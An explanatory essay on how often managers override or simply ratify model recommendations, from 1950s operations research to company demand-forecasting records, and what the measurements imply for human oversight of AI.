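# How often managers override model recommendations, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

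## What it means for a manager to ratify a model's output

In many companies, a model recommends a decision and a manager makes it. The model may forecast next month's sales, suggest a price, size a stock order or score a loan applicant, and the manager can change the result. Firms have worked this way since the 1950s, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on how often managers changed the model's figure, why they did so, and whether the change helped. Some managers changed most of the figures they received, while others changed almost none. This evidence is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because plans to keep people in control of AI systems often rely on the same arrangement. A common worry is that human approval will become a formality as the systems improve. Before we can judge whether the business record supports that worry, we have to define what counts as a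 formality, and a manager's approval of a model's figure is surprisingly hard to interpret.

### Analysts advise, executives decide

The arrangement comes from operations research, also called management science, which is the use of scientific method and mathematics to run large organizations. Miser (1980), in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis*, traces the field to British air defence. An air exercise in July 1938 went badly even though Britain had radar and a good fighter plane, and A. P. Rowe, who led the radar work, proposed research into how to use the two together. Shuchman (1963), in *Scientific Decision Making in Business*, describes a typical wartime job. Aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 50 feet down. Scientists studied the attack records, found that 40% of attacks caught the submarine fully on the surface, and calculated that a 25-foot setting would at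 least triple the chance of success in an average attack. The air force took the advice, and its attacks soon became more than twice as effective.

The scientists in that story made calculations and recommendations, and officers gave the order. Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, wrote this division of labour into the definition of the field. Their *Methods of operations research* (1951) defines operations research as "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations they control. They added that most executive decisions involve more than the quantitative side, a point that *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), a review column in the field's American journal, picked out for comment. *Operations Research with special reference to nonmilitary research* (1951), a National Research Council committee report,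 stated more firmly that analysts supply information and do not replace the executive's judgement, and that responsibility for the decision rests with the administrator "in any case". The committee also expected executives to know the conditions under which a solution held, and made it the analysts' duty to ensure that they did.

### From data to decision

A retail manager may receive hundreds of recommendations a week through a largely automated process, whereas a wartime commander received one at the end of a study. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes this process in clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish clothing chain. Each week, a model used the latest stock and sales figures to forecast demand and search for the prices that would bring in the most revenue under the company's pricing rules. Each country's manager then saw a recommended price and the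 expected revenue for every category of garment. The manager could confirm that price or enter another, in which case the system recalculated the expected revenue. Sales at the confirmed prices then fed into the following week's data.

Loan decisions, stock orders and demand forecasts go through much the same sequence of data, model, recommendation, human decision and outcome. The firm gives the manager discretion, meaning permission to depart from the recommendation. One good reason to depart from it is private information, meaning relevant facts that the manager has and the model lacks. *The Analysts' Bookshelf* made this case with a joke about a story from Morse and Kimball, in which an analyst got rid of a queue at an army kitchen by having soldiers wash their mess kits in three tubs and rinse them in one, instead of using two tubs for each. In the joke, which gives the mess sergeant's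 side, bacteria multiplied in the single rinse tub and nearly a third of the unit fell ill, so the sergeant put in three rinse tubs as soon as the analyst had left.

What the sergeant did at the end is an override: a final human decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Forecasters speak of a judgmental adjustment when the override raises or lowers a statistical forecast. Adherence is a final decision that equals the recommendation, whatever the reason. Ratification is narrower. It is adherence without a judgement of one's own about the case. Two ratios summarize a manager's behaviour:

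override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations

catch rate = overrides of wrong recommendations ÷ all wrong recommendations

A firm needs only the recommendations and the managers' decisions to compute the override rate, and Zara's records held both. To compute the catch rate, the firm must also know whether each recommendation was wrong. It cannot compute a ratification rate from the same records, because ratification depends on what the manager was thinking.

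### Three readings of adherence

A manager who confirms a recommended price of €15 may have worked out a price independently and also arrived at €15. The manager may have had €18 in mind and changed it on seeing the recommendation. Or the manager may not have considered the case at all. The record looks identical each time, since, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca remark of Zara, nobody observed the price the manager would otherwise have set. Only the manager who did not look has plainly ratified. One who was thinking of €18 did form a judgement, though dropping it merely because the model disagreed comes close to ratifying. (The sergeant complied for a while against his own judgement, to humour a visiting scientist. Where managers really have discretion, that should be rare.)

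Researchers who study AI advice have run into the same ambiguity. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and object to agreement as a measure of reliance, because it does not show whether the advice changed the decision or the person and the system merely overlapped. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the point into their definition:

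reliance = probability (final decision = recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own judgement)

Reliance in this sense is undefined when the person and model agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports two simpler measures that together can distinguish between managers with the same override rate. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Suppose one manager initially disagrees with 100 of 1,000 recommendations and switches on 50, while another initially disagrees with 500 of 1,000 and switches on 450. Both override the model 50 times, so both have an agreement fraction of 95%. But the second manager gives up nine times as many initial judgments and has a switch fraction of 90%, compared with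 50% for the first.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two ways to recover the missing judgement. Experimenters can record each person's decision before showing the advice, or compare people who received advice with a control group who did not. Both methods are good at separating persuasion from independent agreement but less useful for detecting ratification. Asking for an answer first makes the person look at the case, which removes the behaviour the experimenter wants to detect. A control group gives only averages, which cannot distinguish a manager who was persuaded from one who never looked. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their assumption that the person has a prediction of their own and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding.

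### A worked example

Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 recommendations from a model and override 50. One studied all 1,000 cases. The other studied 100, overrode half of those, and accepted the other 900 recommendations without studying them. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second manager exercised judgement in only 100 cases and ratified the rest.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and that 30 of the 50 overrides fell on them.

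| | Manager followed | Manager overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound recommendations | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The manager also overrode 20 of the 900 sound recommendations, about 2%. Overriding 50 cases at random would have caught 5 of the wrong ones on average, so the manager showed some ability to tell good recommendations from bad. But the net gain is small. If the decisions are yes-or-no choices, the model alone would have made 100 errors, while the model and manager together made 90, made up of 70 the manager missed and 20 the manager introduced. The gain could be even smaller for prices or order quantities, because a manager can replace a wrong figure with a worse one, and the catch rate still counts that override as a catch.

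Guo and colleagues separate two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too seldom and the other from choosing the wrong advice to follow. Their distinction helps explain the 90 remaining errors. A manager who made only 50 overrides, all of them correcting errors, would have left 50 errors. So 50 of the 90 come from overriding too rarely and 40 from overriding in the wrong places. This standard is harsher than theirs because it counts every missed error, and no manager could be expected to spot them all. Theirs compares people with what a rational decision-maker could have inferred from the information available.

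To reach a catch rate of 30%, the selective manager would need some idea where to look. A random 100 cases would contain about 10 wrong recommendations, but the 100 studied would have to contain at least 30. A manager who knows that a rival is closing a shop nearby, and checks only the products this affects, might reach that rate. Accepting the other 900 recommendations without study would then be a sensible use of scarce attention. The National Research Council committee counted a similar effect among the benefits of its new science: where the analysis fully solved a problem, the executive gained time for problems that needed seasoned judgement.

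### What a low override rate leaves open

The table also shows how the override rate is put together:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are sound × rate of overriding sound ones)

In the example, the override rate is 10% × 30% plus 90% × 2.2%, or 5%. The rate would also be 5% if a model erred 5% of the time and its manager caught every error and changed nothing else, or if a model erred 40% of the time and its manager changed every twentieth figure without reading it. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that the model is good or that oversight is absent. It can even result from earlier oversight. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point to several cases in which researchers or firms improved an algorithm after finding out why its users kept departing from it.

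A manager's override rate and the model's error rate together set an upper limit on the share of errors the manager could have caught. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) treats an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. In the worked example, the manager accepted 95% of recommendations from a model that was right 90% of the time. For every 1,000 recommendations, the model made 100 errors and the manager overrode 50, so the manager could have caught at most half the errors, however carefully they read.

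In the laboratory, researchers can also measure the catch rate, because they know the right answers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and sorted the decisions into the same four cells as the table above. Some participants could also see separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more but were no better at finding errors, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

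Firms seldom know the correct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) observes of laboratory measures that comparing a decision with the advice doesn't require a correct answer, but measuring overreliance does. This is much of the reason override rates are common in the business literature and catch rates are scarce. Demand forecasts are the easiest case because the firm observes sales regardless of the manager's forecast. Anyone can then score the model's forecast and the manager's against those sales, unless empty shelves hid part of the demand. When a manager overrides a recommended price, the firm sees what sold at the price it charged but not what would have sold at the recommended one.

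The catch rate is even harder to measure in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment data only for the applications its loan officers approved, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If an officer lends against the model's advice, the borrower's repayments will show whether the model was wrong, but if the officer overrides a recommendation to lend, there is no loan and so no repayment data to check.

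D'Amour also describes a second gap, which is that nobody can observe how the same officer would have decided the same case without the AI. A randomized trial gets around part of this. If officers make some decisions with the model's help and others without it, statisticians can work out the difference in accuracy between the two groups, even though many outcomes stay hidden. They can only put bounds on how accurate the model would have been alone, and those bounds widen with the number of applicants whom officers refused and the model would have accepted. Such a trial can show whether the model's help improves accuracy, but not what share of its wrong recommendations a given officer catches.

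### Formal and real authority

The 1951 committee's rule that responsibility rests with the administrator concerns formal authority, the right to make the decision. Economists distinguish this from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. In the worked example, both managers hold formal authority over all 1,000 decisions. The thorough manager also has real authority over them, at least to the extent that he or she can recognize a bad recommendation. The selective manager's real authority over the 900 unread cases is doubtful, and depends on whether something would have prompted a closer look if one of those recommendations had been badly wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca consider an extreme case, in which managers face too many prices and defer to the algorithm, in effect taking themselves out of the decision.

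Even a manager who reads every case may still lack real authority. The 1953 article *Operational Research as a Science* describes the popular picture of an executive at a desk, making one decision after another, whose success depends partly on judgement and partly on how other people present the facts. The reviewer in *The Analysts' Bookshelf* thought Morse and Kimball's own definition gave too much away here. Once analysts supply a quantitative basis for a decision, the reviewer joked, even an executive can cope with it, needing only to tell two from four. The same review complained that the book's analysis of whether to put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships lacked any estimate of how often the ships were attacked. An executive who asked for that estimate would have had some control over the decision, but one who just compared the figures supplied and signed would have had little more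 than formal authority.

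## What managers and analysts reported from the 1950s to the 2000s

In 1953 a reviewer joked that once analysts had supplied the numbers, an executive needed only to tell two from four. But over the next 25 years, most analysts who wrote about their work complained that managers carried on as before after receiving their models' recommendations.

In the 1950s, large companies were installing their first computers to automate clerical work and hiring many middle managers. In *Management in the 1980s* (1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that computers and operations research would reverse that growth. Specialists would take over much of middle managers' planning, the remaining middle-management jobs would become more routine, and large companies would return decisions to top management. Under this forecast, middle managers would lose most of their discretion and have little opportunity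 to override a model.

### A rule for a paint factory

Production scheduling looked like a good candidate for such a change. Each month a factory must decide how much to make and how many people to employ. Matching output to orders means repeated hiring, layoffs and overtime, while keeping output steady means that stocks pile up or orders go unfilled. Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, presented a method they had developed with a manufacturer's help. It became known as the linear decision rule. John Muth also worked on its first test, in a paint factory.

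A simplified version for a single month shows how the rule works. Let P be production, N the amount the present workforce can make in normal hours, and R the amount required to fill expected orders and bring stocks to their target. Suppose costs rise with the square of the distance from each:

cost = a(P − N)² + b(P − R)²

Here a and b measure how expensive each kind of miss is. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest level of production:

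P = (aN + bR) ÷ (a + b)

This is a weighted average. If N is 1,000 gallons, R is 1,200 and the two kinds of miss are equally expensive, the factory should make 1,100. The full rule covers the next several months, includes more kinds of cost and has a second formula for workforce size, but it is still a set of weighted sums.

Companies did not adopt the linear decision rule, despite its elegance. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* (1978) called it an implementation failure and reported no known use by any company more than twenty years after the rule was published. The appraisal reworked the original cost comparisons for the paint company and attributed virtually all of the reported savings to better control of total stocks. A manager could have achieved those savings without the rule, which planned stocks, workforce and production together.

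### Recommendations nobody acted on

Churchman (1964), in *Knowledge and Action*, reports one of the few attempts to count how often managers took analysts' advice. His graduate students wrote to the people who wrote the cases published in the first six years of the journal *Operations Research* and asked how far management had carried out the recommendations. The students did not find sufficient evidence in any case that management had accepted them. This does not show that managers refused, since some of the writers may not have known what happened next. Churchman also observes that a model's recommendations are often close to what the company already does, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone adopted them.

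Churchman and a colleague, Philburn Ratoosh, then tried to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. Five people ran a small imaginary firm, with instructions that contained everything they needed to work out the right decisions. In some groups, one member had done the analysis beforehand and had to persuade the others, who almost always turned the recommendations down. Presenting the solution in graphs, simple arithmetic, plain language or equations, whole or in pieces, made no difference. Churchman attributed the failure to a lack of attention. The players quickly formed coalitions, agreed that the important things were how they had organized themselves and avoiding losses, and became too busy to consider advice in unfamiliar terms. This is something like the reverse of ratification, because the players departed from the recommendation without forming a view of it.

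Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, called this the problem of implementation and reviewed opinions about how to solve it. They described four possible relationships:

- separate functions, in which the researcher designs a solution and the manager accepts or rejects it;
- communication, in which the manager learns enough science to follow the researcher;
- persuasion, in which the researcher studies the manager in order to win acceptance;
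- mutual understanding, which the two authors favoured.

Several scholars replied in the same journal that October. Evan (1965) thought that separate functions were probably the most common arrangement in industry and that mutual understanding was "rare indeed". Vollmer (1965) warned that, under persuasion, researchers who do not understand a manager's problems may talk the manager into something that damages the company.

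Beer (1965), a British consultant, denied that advice and decision were separate. He argued that analysts often make the decision themselves through how they model the situation and which evidence they select. He imagined an analyst who leaves a manager to choose between a course with a 75% chance of a $1 million profit and one with a 90% chance of bankruptcy, which is no real choice. He also said that a manager who accepts a proposal is accepting the analyst more than the proposal. If he was right, the few managers who did adopt recommendations in this period may have had little real authority over them. Bennis (1965) came close to recommending this. He admired the original article but doubted that managers and researchers needed to understand each other so deeply, since he had seen them collaborate well on trust alone. Trust may well get a recommendation adopted, but a manager who relies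 on it has no independent way to notice when the analyst is wrong.

John Little, who built marketing models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened *Models and Managers* (1970) by saying that the field's big problem was that "managers practically never use" its models. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he recalled the four obstacles he had in mind. First, good models were hard to find, and many left out the things a manager could control. Second, estimating the models' numerical values from data was even harder. Third, managers did not understand the models and fell back on very simple ones of their own, often considering one factor at a time. Fourth, most models were incomplete on critical issues, often because nobody had a credible way to measure them. Only the third obstacle concerns the manager's abilities. Little's remedy was to build models that were simple,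 hard to get absurd answers from, easy to control, adaptable to new information, complete on the important issues, and easy to communicate with. Where data were missing, he was willing to use the manager's own estimates.

The most quoted testimony came from C. Jackson Grayson, a business school dean with a Harvard doctorate who knew management science well. For sixteen months in the early 1970s, he chaired the Price Commission, which ran President Nixon's price controls. In a 1973 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, he wrote that he had used "absolutely none" of the tools of management science explicitly. He blamed a shortage of time, inaccessible data, resistance to change, slow answers from analysts, and simplifications that made the answers invalid. He did not think models would have helped him do better. *Managers without Management Science?* (1975) replied, "How does he know?"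 Neither Grayson nor his critics could know, because nobody ran a second Price Commission with models.

Some analysts largely agreed with him. *Perspectives on MS Applications* (1974) admitted that analysts tended to over-research and over-model problems and to deliver far more than management wanted. Russell Ackoff, one of the field's American pioneers, went furthest. An obituary from INFORMS (2009), the main professional society, recalls his verdict that "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried." In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), he blamed academic researchers for much of the damage and criticized the field's attachment to optimization and objectivity. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, the paper argues that managers face "messes", whole systems of changing problems that affect one another, rather than separate problems.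 An analyst who isolates one problem and optimizes it may therefore solve a problem the manager does not have.

### Bowman's rule: the manager without the scatter

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, had already gone further than Little, who used managers' estimates to fill gaps in a model. Bowman proposed basing the model itself on managers' decisions. He began with the same problem of scheduling production and employment, but he took the weights in his rules from management's past decisions instead of calculating them from costs.

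In the simplified paint factory, an analyst would first collect the manager's production figure for each past month, along with the values of N and R at the time. The analyst would then use regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce a set of figures, to estimate how much weight the manager usually gave to each. The result might be 60% on normal output and 40% on required output. From then on, the factory would apply those weights every month without exception. To test whether this rule helps, the analyst would use one cost formula to compare the cost of the manager's actual decisions with what the rule's decisions would have cost over the same months.

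It may seem odd that a copy of the manager could beat the manager. Bowman's theory was that experienced managers make good decisions on average but vary too much around that average. When costs rise with the square of the error, scatter is expensive:

average extra cost = k × (bias² + variance)

In this formula, k sets how fast costs rise, bias is the manager's average error, and variance measures how widely the decisions scatter around their average. The rule removes the variance but keeps the bias.

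Suppose the best output is 1,000 gallons in each of two months, and an error costs 10 cents times the square of its size in gallons. The manager makes 1,070 gallons in the first month and 970 in the second. The average is 20 gallons too high, but the errors of 70 and 30 gallons cost $490 and $90, or an average of $290 a month. A rule that set production at the manager's average of 1,020 gallons in both months would cost $40 a month. Now suppose the manager made 1,070 gallons because a customer had just promised a large order and 970 because another had cancelled, and these were exactly the right amounts. The manager's decisions would then cost nothing extra, and the rule would cost $250 a month. Whether the rule helps depends on whether the manager's variation was noise or private information, and the production figures are identical in either case.

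Bowman illustrated and tested his ideas on half a dozen cases. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, compared managers' production decisions at an electronics firm with a rule based on their average behaviour. The rule did considerably better than the managers' initial plans, which they made knowing little about future sales. The managers did clearly better than the rule when they revised those plans with reliable information about sales of specific items. Remus (1978), in *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, fitted rules of this kind to the decisions of players in a business game. The rules fitted well, and the players' inconsistency and bias were each linearly related to their rank in the game.

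Kunreuther's result comes from one company, but it suggests that managers should be free to override a forecast if they have learned something since it was made. They should probably not change it merely because they feel differently this month.

### Were managers right to ignore the models?

Managers may have left early models unused because they could tell the models were poor. If so, this would be an encouraging precedent for human oversight, because people withheld their trust until a model had proved reliable.

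The first half of that claim has a good deal of support. The paint-factory rule seems to have offered little beyond better stock control. Three of Little's four obstacles were faults in the models or their data. Churchman himself recalled a vice president of sales who forecast better than any statistical method his team knew. Beer's managers cared more about policies that would hold up under changing conditions than about maximizing profit, so they had good reason to ignore a model designed to maximize profit.

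The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the organizers of the national operations research society's 25th anniversary asked members to describe one project that had failed and one that had succeeded, with reasons. Tilanus (1983), in *Failures and successes of quantitative methods in management*, classified the reasons given in 58 cases. The analysts offered 79 reasons for failure. The most common, given 15 times, was a mismatch between the model and the problem. Another 7 were that the model was too complex, and 5 that it took too much computer time. The analysts cited too little user involvement 7 times and too little user understanding 6 times. They cited lack of support from higher management only 3 times, although advocates of the field often treated such support as the key to success. Tilanus warned that the analysts were judging their own work and would tend not to blame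 themselves, which makes their frequent criticism of the models more convincing.

The second half of the claim, that managers could tell, is much weaker. Churchman's players rejected correct solutions, however they were presented. Kunreuther's managers would have made better initial plans with a rule. Little mentions two field experiments with control groups in which people made better decisions with a model that included their own estimates. Laboratory results were mixed, and in one pair of experiments such models made decisions worse on average. Managers and officials also trusted models that had not passed a test. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, describes the central models in combat analysis as almost entirely unvalidated and notes that people often used such models anyway.

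A manager who throws away every report will avoid nearly all of the wrong recommendations, for a catch rate close to 100%, and will also lose nearly all of the sound ones. If most early models were bad, this was reasonable. But it takes no skill at telling good recommendations from bad, so it gives no reason to expect that the same manager would spot the occasional bad recommendation from a model that was usually right. The early record therefore supports the view that managers were often right to ignore models, but it does not show that they were good at overseeing them.

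### What surveys could measure

Most of the accounts so far came from analysts, who had their own reasons for thinking that managers did not listen, and from the small share of projects that were published. Beer doubted that British analysts had published even 5% of their civil work in twenty years. Surveys were meant to be more representative, but the five mail surveys of the profession or of firms that Tilanus lists had response rates of only 24% to 37%, and people who used models were presumably more inclined to reply. His own collection was no more representative, since the organizers telephoned 413 people and received 36 papers. It also could not show how often projects failed, because the organizers had asked for equal numbers of failures and successes.

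Other surveys asked about attitudes. *Management Implementation of Scientific Research* (Dyckman, 1967), for example, studied what managers and researchers thought would improve implementation. Such surveys can show why people say they reject models and whether a company adopted one, but an override rate cannot be calculated from them because that requires comparing each recommendation with the final decision. Many of the managers in these accounts rejected the whole system before they received regular recommendations they could override.

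Forecasting is the area where surveys come closest to the daily use of models. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them in the United States:

| How the forecast was made | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Statistical method only | 25% |
| Judgement only | 25% |
| Statistical method combined with judgement | 50% |

The quarter of forecasts that rested on judgement alone had no model recommendation to override, so they do not belong in an override rate. Among the remaining 75%, two-thirds involved some judgement. If all of those differed from the statistical figure, the override rate would be 67%. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, since a forecaster can consider a figure without changing it. Even so, these managers were far from either ignoring models or approving whatever they were given. Leavitt and Whisler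 had expected specialists and computers to take over this sort of planning by the 1980s. Two decades after that, most of the forecasters in the survey still regarded judgement as important or very important.

The same survey contains a warning about relying on what people say they do. In it, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin also studied four companies directly, and none of the four collected this information effectively. (Those companies' forecast records, which do contain individual overrides, showed adjustments to 75% of forecasts on average.)

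### Models that managers stopped noticing

By 2004 Little's complaint had changed. More managers than ever were using models, he wrote, but many did not realize it. Supermarket checkouts had begun producing large amounts of data in the late 1970s, and by the mid-1980s marketing managers had about a thousand times as much data as before. They had once leafed through reports of 50 to 100 pages, but now there was too much to read that way. Firms such as Information Resources and ACNielsen processed the data and sold manufacturers figures such as price elasticity, which measures how much sales respond to a change in price. Estimating such a figure requires a model with assumptions about how promotions and displays work, but Little noticed that managers simply called the results "data".

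These managers still had their formal authority, and they may well have argued at length about what price to set. But they could not override a model they did not know was there, and no record of their decisions would show that they had followed one. Little was not sure this was a bad thing. He expected it to become more common, and thought companies could automate many routine marketing tasks as long as managers reviewed them periodically.

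His commentary also quotes Marshall Fisher, who had built models for logistics and scheduling and had seen models succeed in two ways. Some ran without human involvement, such as a system that planned delivery routes overnight or one that set reorder points for millions of combinations of shop and product. These had to be very accurate, and they could run as black boxes after a period of validation. Others were used under a manager's direction. For these, Fisher found that a simple, transparent model beat a sophisticated one every time, because the managers responsible would not carry out recommendations they did not understand. Most of Fisher's failures had come from giving such managers a black box. But after a simple model had been in use for a while, its user might tire of looking after it and have a clearer idea of what it should do. Fisher found that the decision could then sometimes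 be automated completely.

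## Company records of demand forecasts

Demand planners forecast how much of each product customers will buy, so that the company can make or order the right amount. Unlike the marketing managers who mistook model outputs for data, planners know that the forecast they are given comes from a model, and they can change it. Several companies have given researchers the model's forecasts, the planners' forecasts and the actual sales for thousands of products. These records show how often planners overrode the model and whether their changes made the forecasts more accurate.

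### From the system's forecast to the final one

A forecasting system usually works from a product's past sales and little else. Many systems use a version of exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form is:

new forecast = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × previous forecast

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the forecast responds to recent sales. If α is 0.2 and the company sold 1,200 units after forecasting 1,000, the new forecast is 1,040. The formula doesn't account for a promotion planned for next month.

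In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) observed companies where staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the system's figures. They considered promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news from customers, then agreed on a final forecast. *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, by Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, gives four reasons why planners change a figure: they may know about a special event, want to match a target set by senior managers, want to feel that a forecast from a black box is their own, or see a pattern in random ups and downs. Only the first reason clearly involves private information about demand.

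Companies often judge the result by forecast value added:

forecast value added = error of the system's forecast − error of the final forecast

A positive value means that the planner helped. Doherty (2024) describes the method as a way to cut waste by checking the contribution of each department that touches the forecast. The error is usually the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales. In the following made-up example, a planner changes three forecasts out of four:

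| Product | System forecast | Final forecast | Sales | System error | Final error | Value added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140 | 125 | 20% | 12% | +8 |
| B | 200 | 180 | 160 | 25% | 12.5% | +12.5 |
| C | 500 | 550 | 400 | 25% | 37.5% | −12.5 |
| D | 300 | 300 | 250 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Average | | | | 22.5% | 20.5% | +2 |

The planner's change on A was too large but still brought the forecast closer to actual sales. The change on B was too small, and the change on C went in the wrong direction. Petropoulos and colleagues put all three cases on one scale by dividing the planner's change by the change that would have been perfect, which gives 1.6 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Any value between 0 and 2 means the adjustment improved the forecast, so a planner who gets the direction right improves it with any change less than twice the perfect one.

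A demand forecast can be at most 100% below actual sales, but there is no limit to how far above them it can be. If a planner forecasts 100 units and the company sells 10, the error is 900%. A few errors like this can dominate an average, so the median is useful as well.

### Four British-based companies

The best-known records come from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues obtained more than 60,000 of these companies' forecasts, mostly from 2004 and 2005. The retailer's data covered two groups of products.

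| Company | Forecasts | Products | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company (monthly) | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food manufacturer (monthly) | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Cleaning products (monthly) | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first group (weekly) | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second group (weekly) | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |
| All | 66,068 | 1,536 | 19% |

In their better-known article on the same companies, Fildes and Goodwin give slightly different figures: 91% at the food manufacturer, about 8% at the retailer and 75% on average. That average is much closer to the rate for the three manufacturers, about 70%, than to the rate for all four companies. Planners changed only 19% of all the forecasts in the table, because the retailer supplied most of them, and even a simple average of the four companies' rates would be below 60%.

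The manufacturers put a lot of work into these changes. The drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Many of the resulting changes were tiny, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some planners adjusted forecasts mainly to show that they were doing their job. A consultant also told them, anecdotally, that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early. Later, people are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, so they ratify the remaining forecasts with little scrutiny.

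### Which adjustments helped

Fildes and colleagues compared the errors of the system and final forecasts, and separated the forecasts that planners raised from those they lowered or left alone. (They trimmed the most extreme values from the means.)

| | Forecasts | Mean error: system → final | Median error: system → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
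| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 60.5% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 19.3% | 13.5% |

Lowering a forecast worked much better than raising one. At the manufacturers, downward changes cut the mean error by about 20 points, while upward changes added about 10. Together, the changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 points. Part of the contrast comes from the quirk in percentage errors, since upward changes did improve the manufacturers' median error. But planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast (34% of the time) than when they lowered one (28%). Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They checked whether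 planners had merely expected a promotion to take effect too early, and found no sign of it.

Fildes and Goodwin estimate that a ban on upward changes would have improved accuracy at the manufacturers by over 20 points instead of 3.6. That seems too high, because 20 points is the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered. The average gain across all 7,405 forecasts they changed would have been about 9 points, which is still more than twice what they achieved.

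Larger changes also did better than smaller ones. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the larger half of their changes went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Planners probably make a big change only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), adds that small changes often damaged accuracy. However, forbidding small changes did not help when the researchers tested that rule on later data in the 2006 paper. The worst damage came from large upward changes, which the rule still allowed, and many of the small downward changes it removed had been slightly useful.

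Another rule averaged the system's forecast and the planner's. At the manufacturers, it reduced the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% when planners had raised the system's forecast, but increased it from 29.8% to 49.3% when they had lowered it.

The retailer's upward changes look very poor as forecasts, partly because its forecasters were often estimating how much stock shops should hold so that they rarely ran out, rather than how much they would sell. If the system predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe, and everyone called the result a forecast. This could be a sensible decision about stock, although the retailer had never worked out how large a safety margin it wanted. The confusion is probably common. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes experiments in which people let stock targets influence their forecasts even after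 clear instructions not to.

Judging by the median error, the manufacturers' planners changed the forecasts that most needed changing. The system's median error was about 20% on the forecasts they changed and 14% on those they left alone. The retailer's forecasters also tended to pick out forecasts with larger errors. The records can't give a simple catch rate for oversight, because every forecast is off by some amount and there is no clean line between wrong recommendations and sound ones.

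The forecasts that the manufacturers left alone look worse when judged by their mean error, which was 60.5%. Some of them must have been wildly wrong, yet nobody corrected them. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given a mean error of 37.5% on much the same forecasts. So in at least some cases, a planner should have noticed from the latest sales figure that something was wrong.

Planners had little chance to learn from such misses. The software did not show past errors clearly, and the companies kept poor records of why planners had changed a forecast.

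### Two drug companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed the British-based drug company over fifteen years. Its managers had chosen their forecasting system by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use, and the marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. They believed they used the system extensively, but they produced most forecasts by overriding its statistical output. They had little training in the software and had lost the manual long before.

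Some of these overrides were reasonable, because the system could only extend straight-line trends, while managers expected a drug's sales to climb as doctors came to know it, level off, and fall when the patent expired. Planners could type in a new forecast, or they could change the system's settings or the number of past months it used until the forecast looked right. The second method is also an override in substance, but it isn't counted if the altered figure is recorded as the system's own forecast, so the 63% override rate for this company may be too low.

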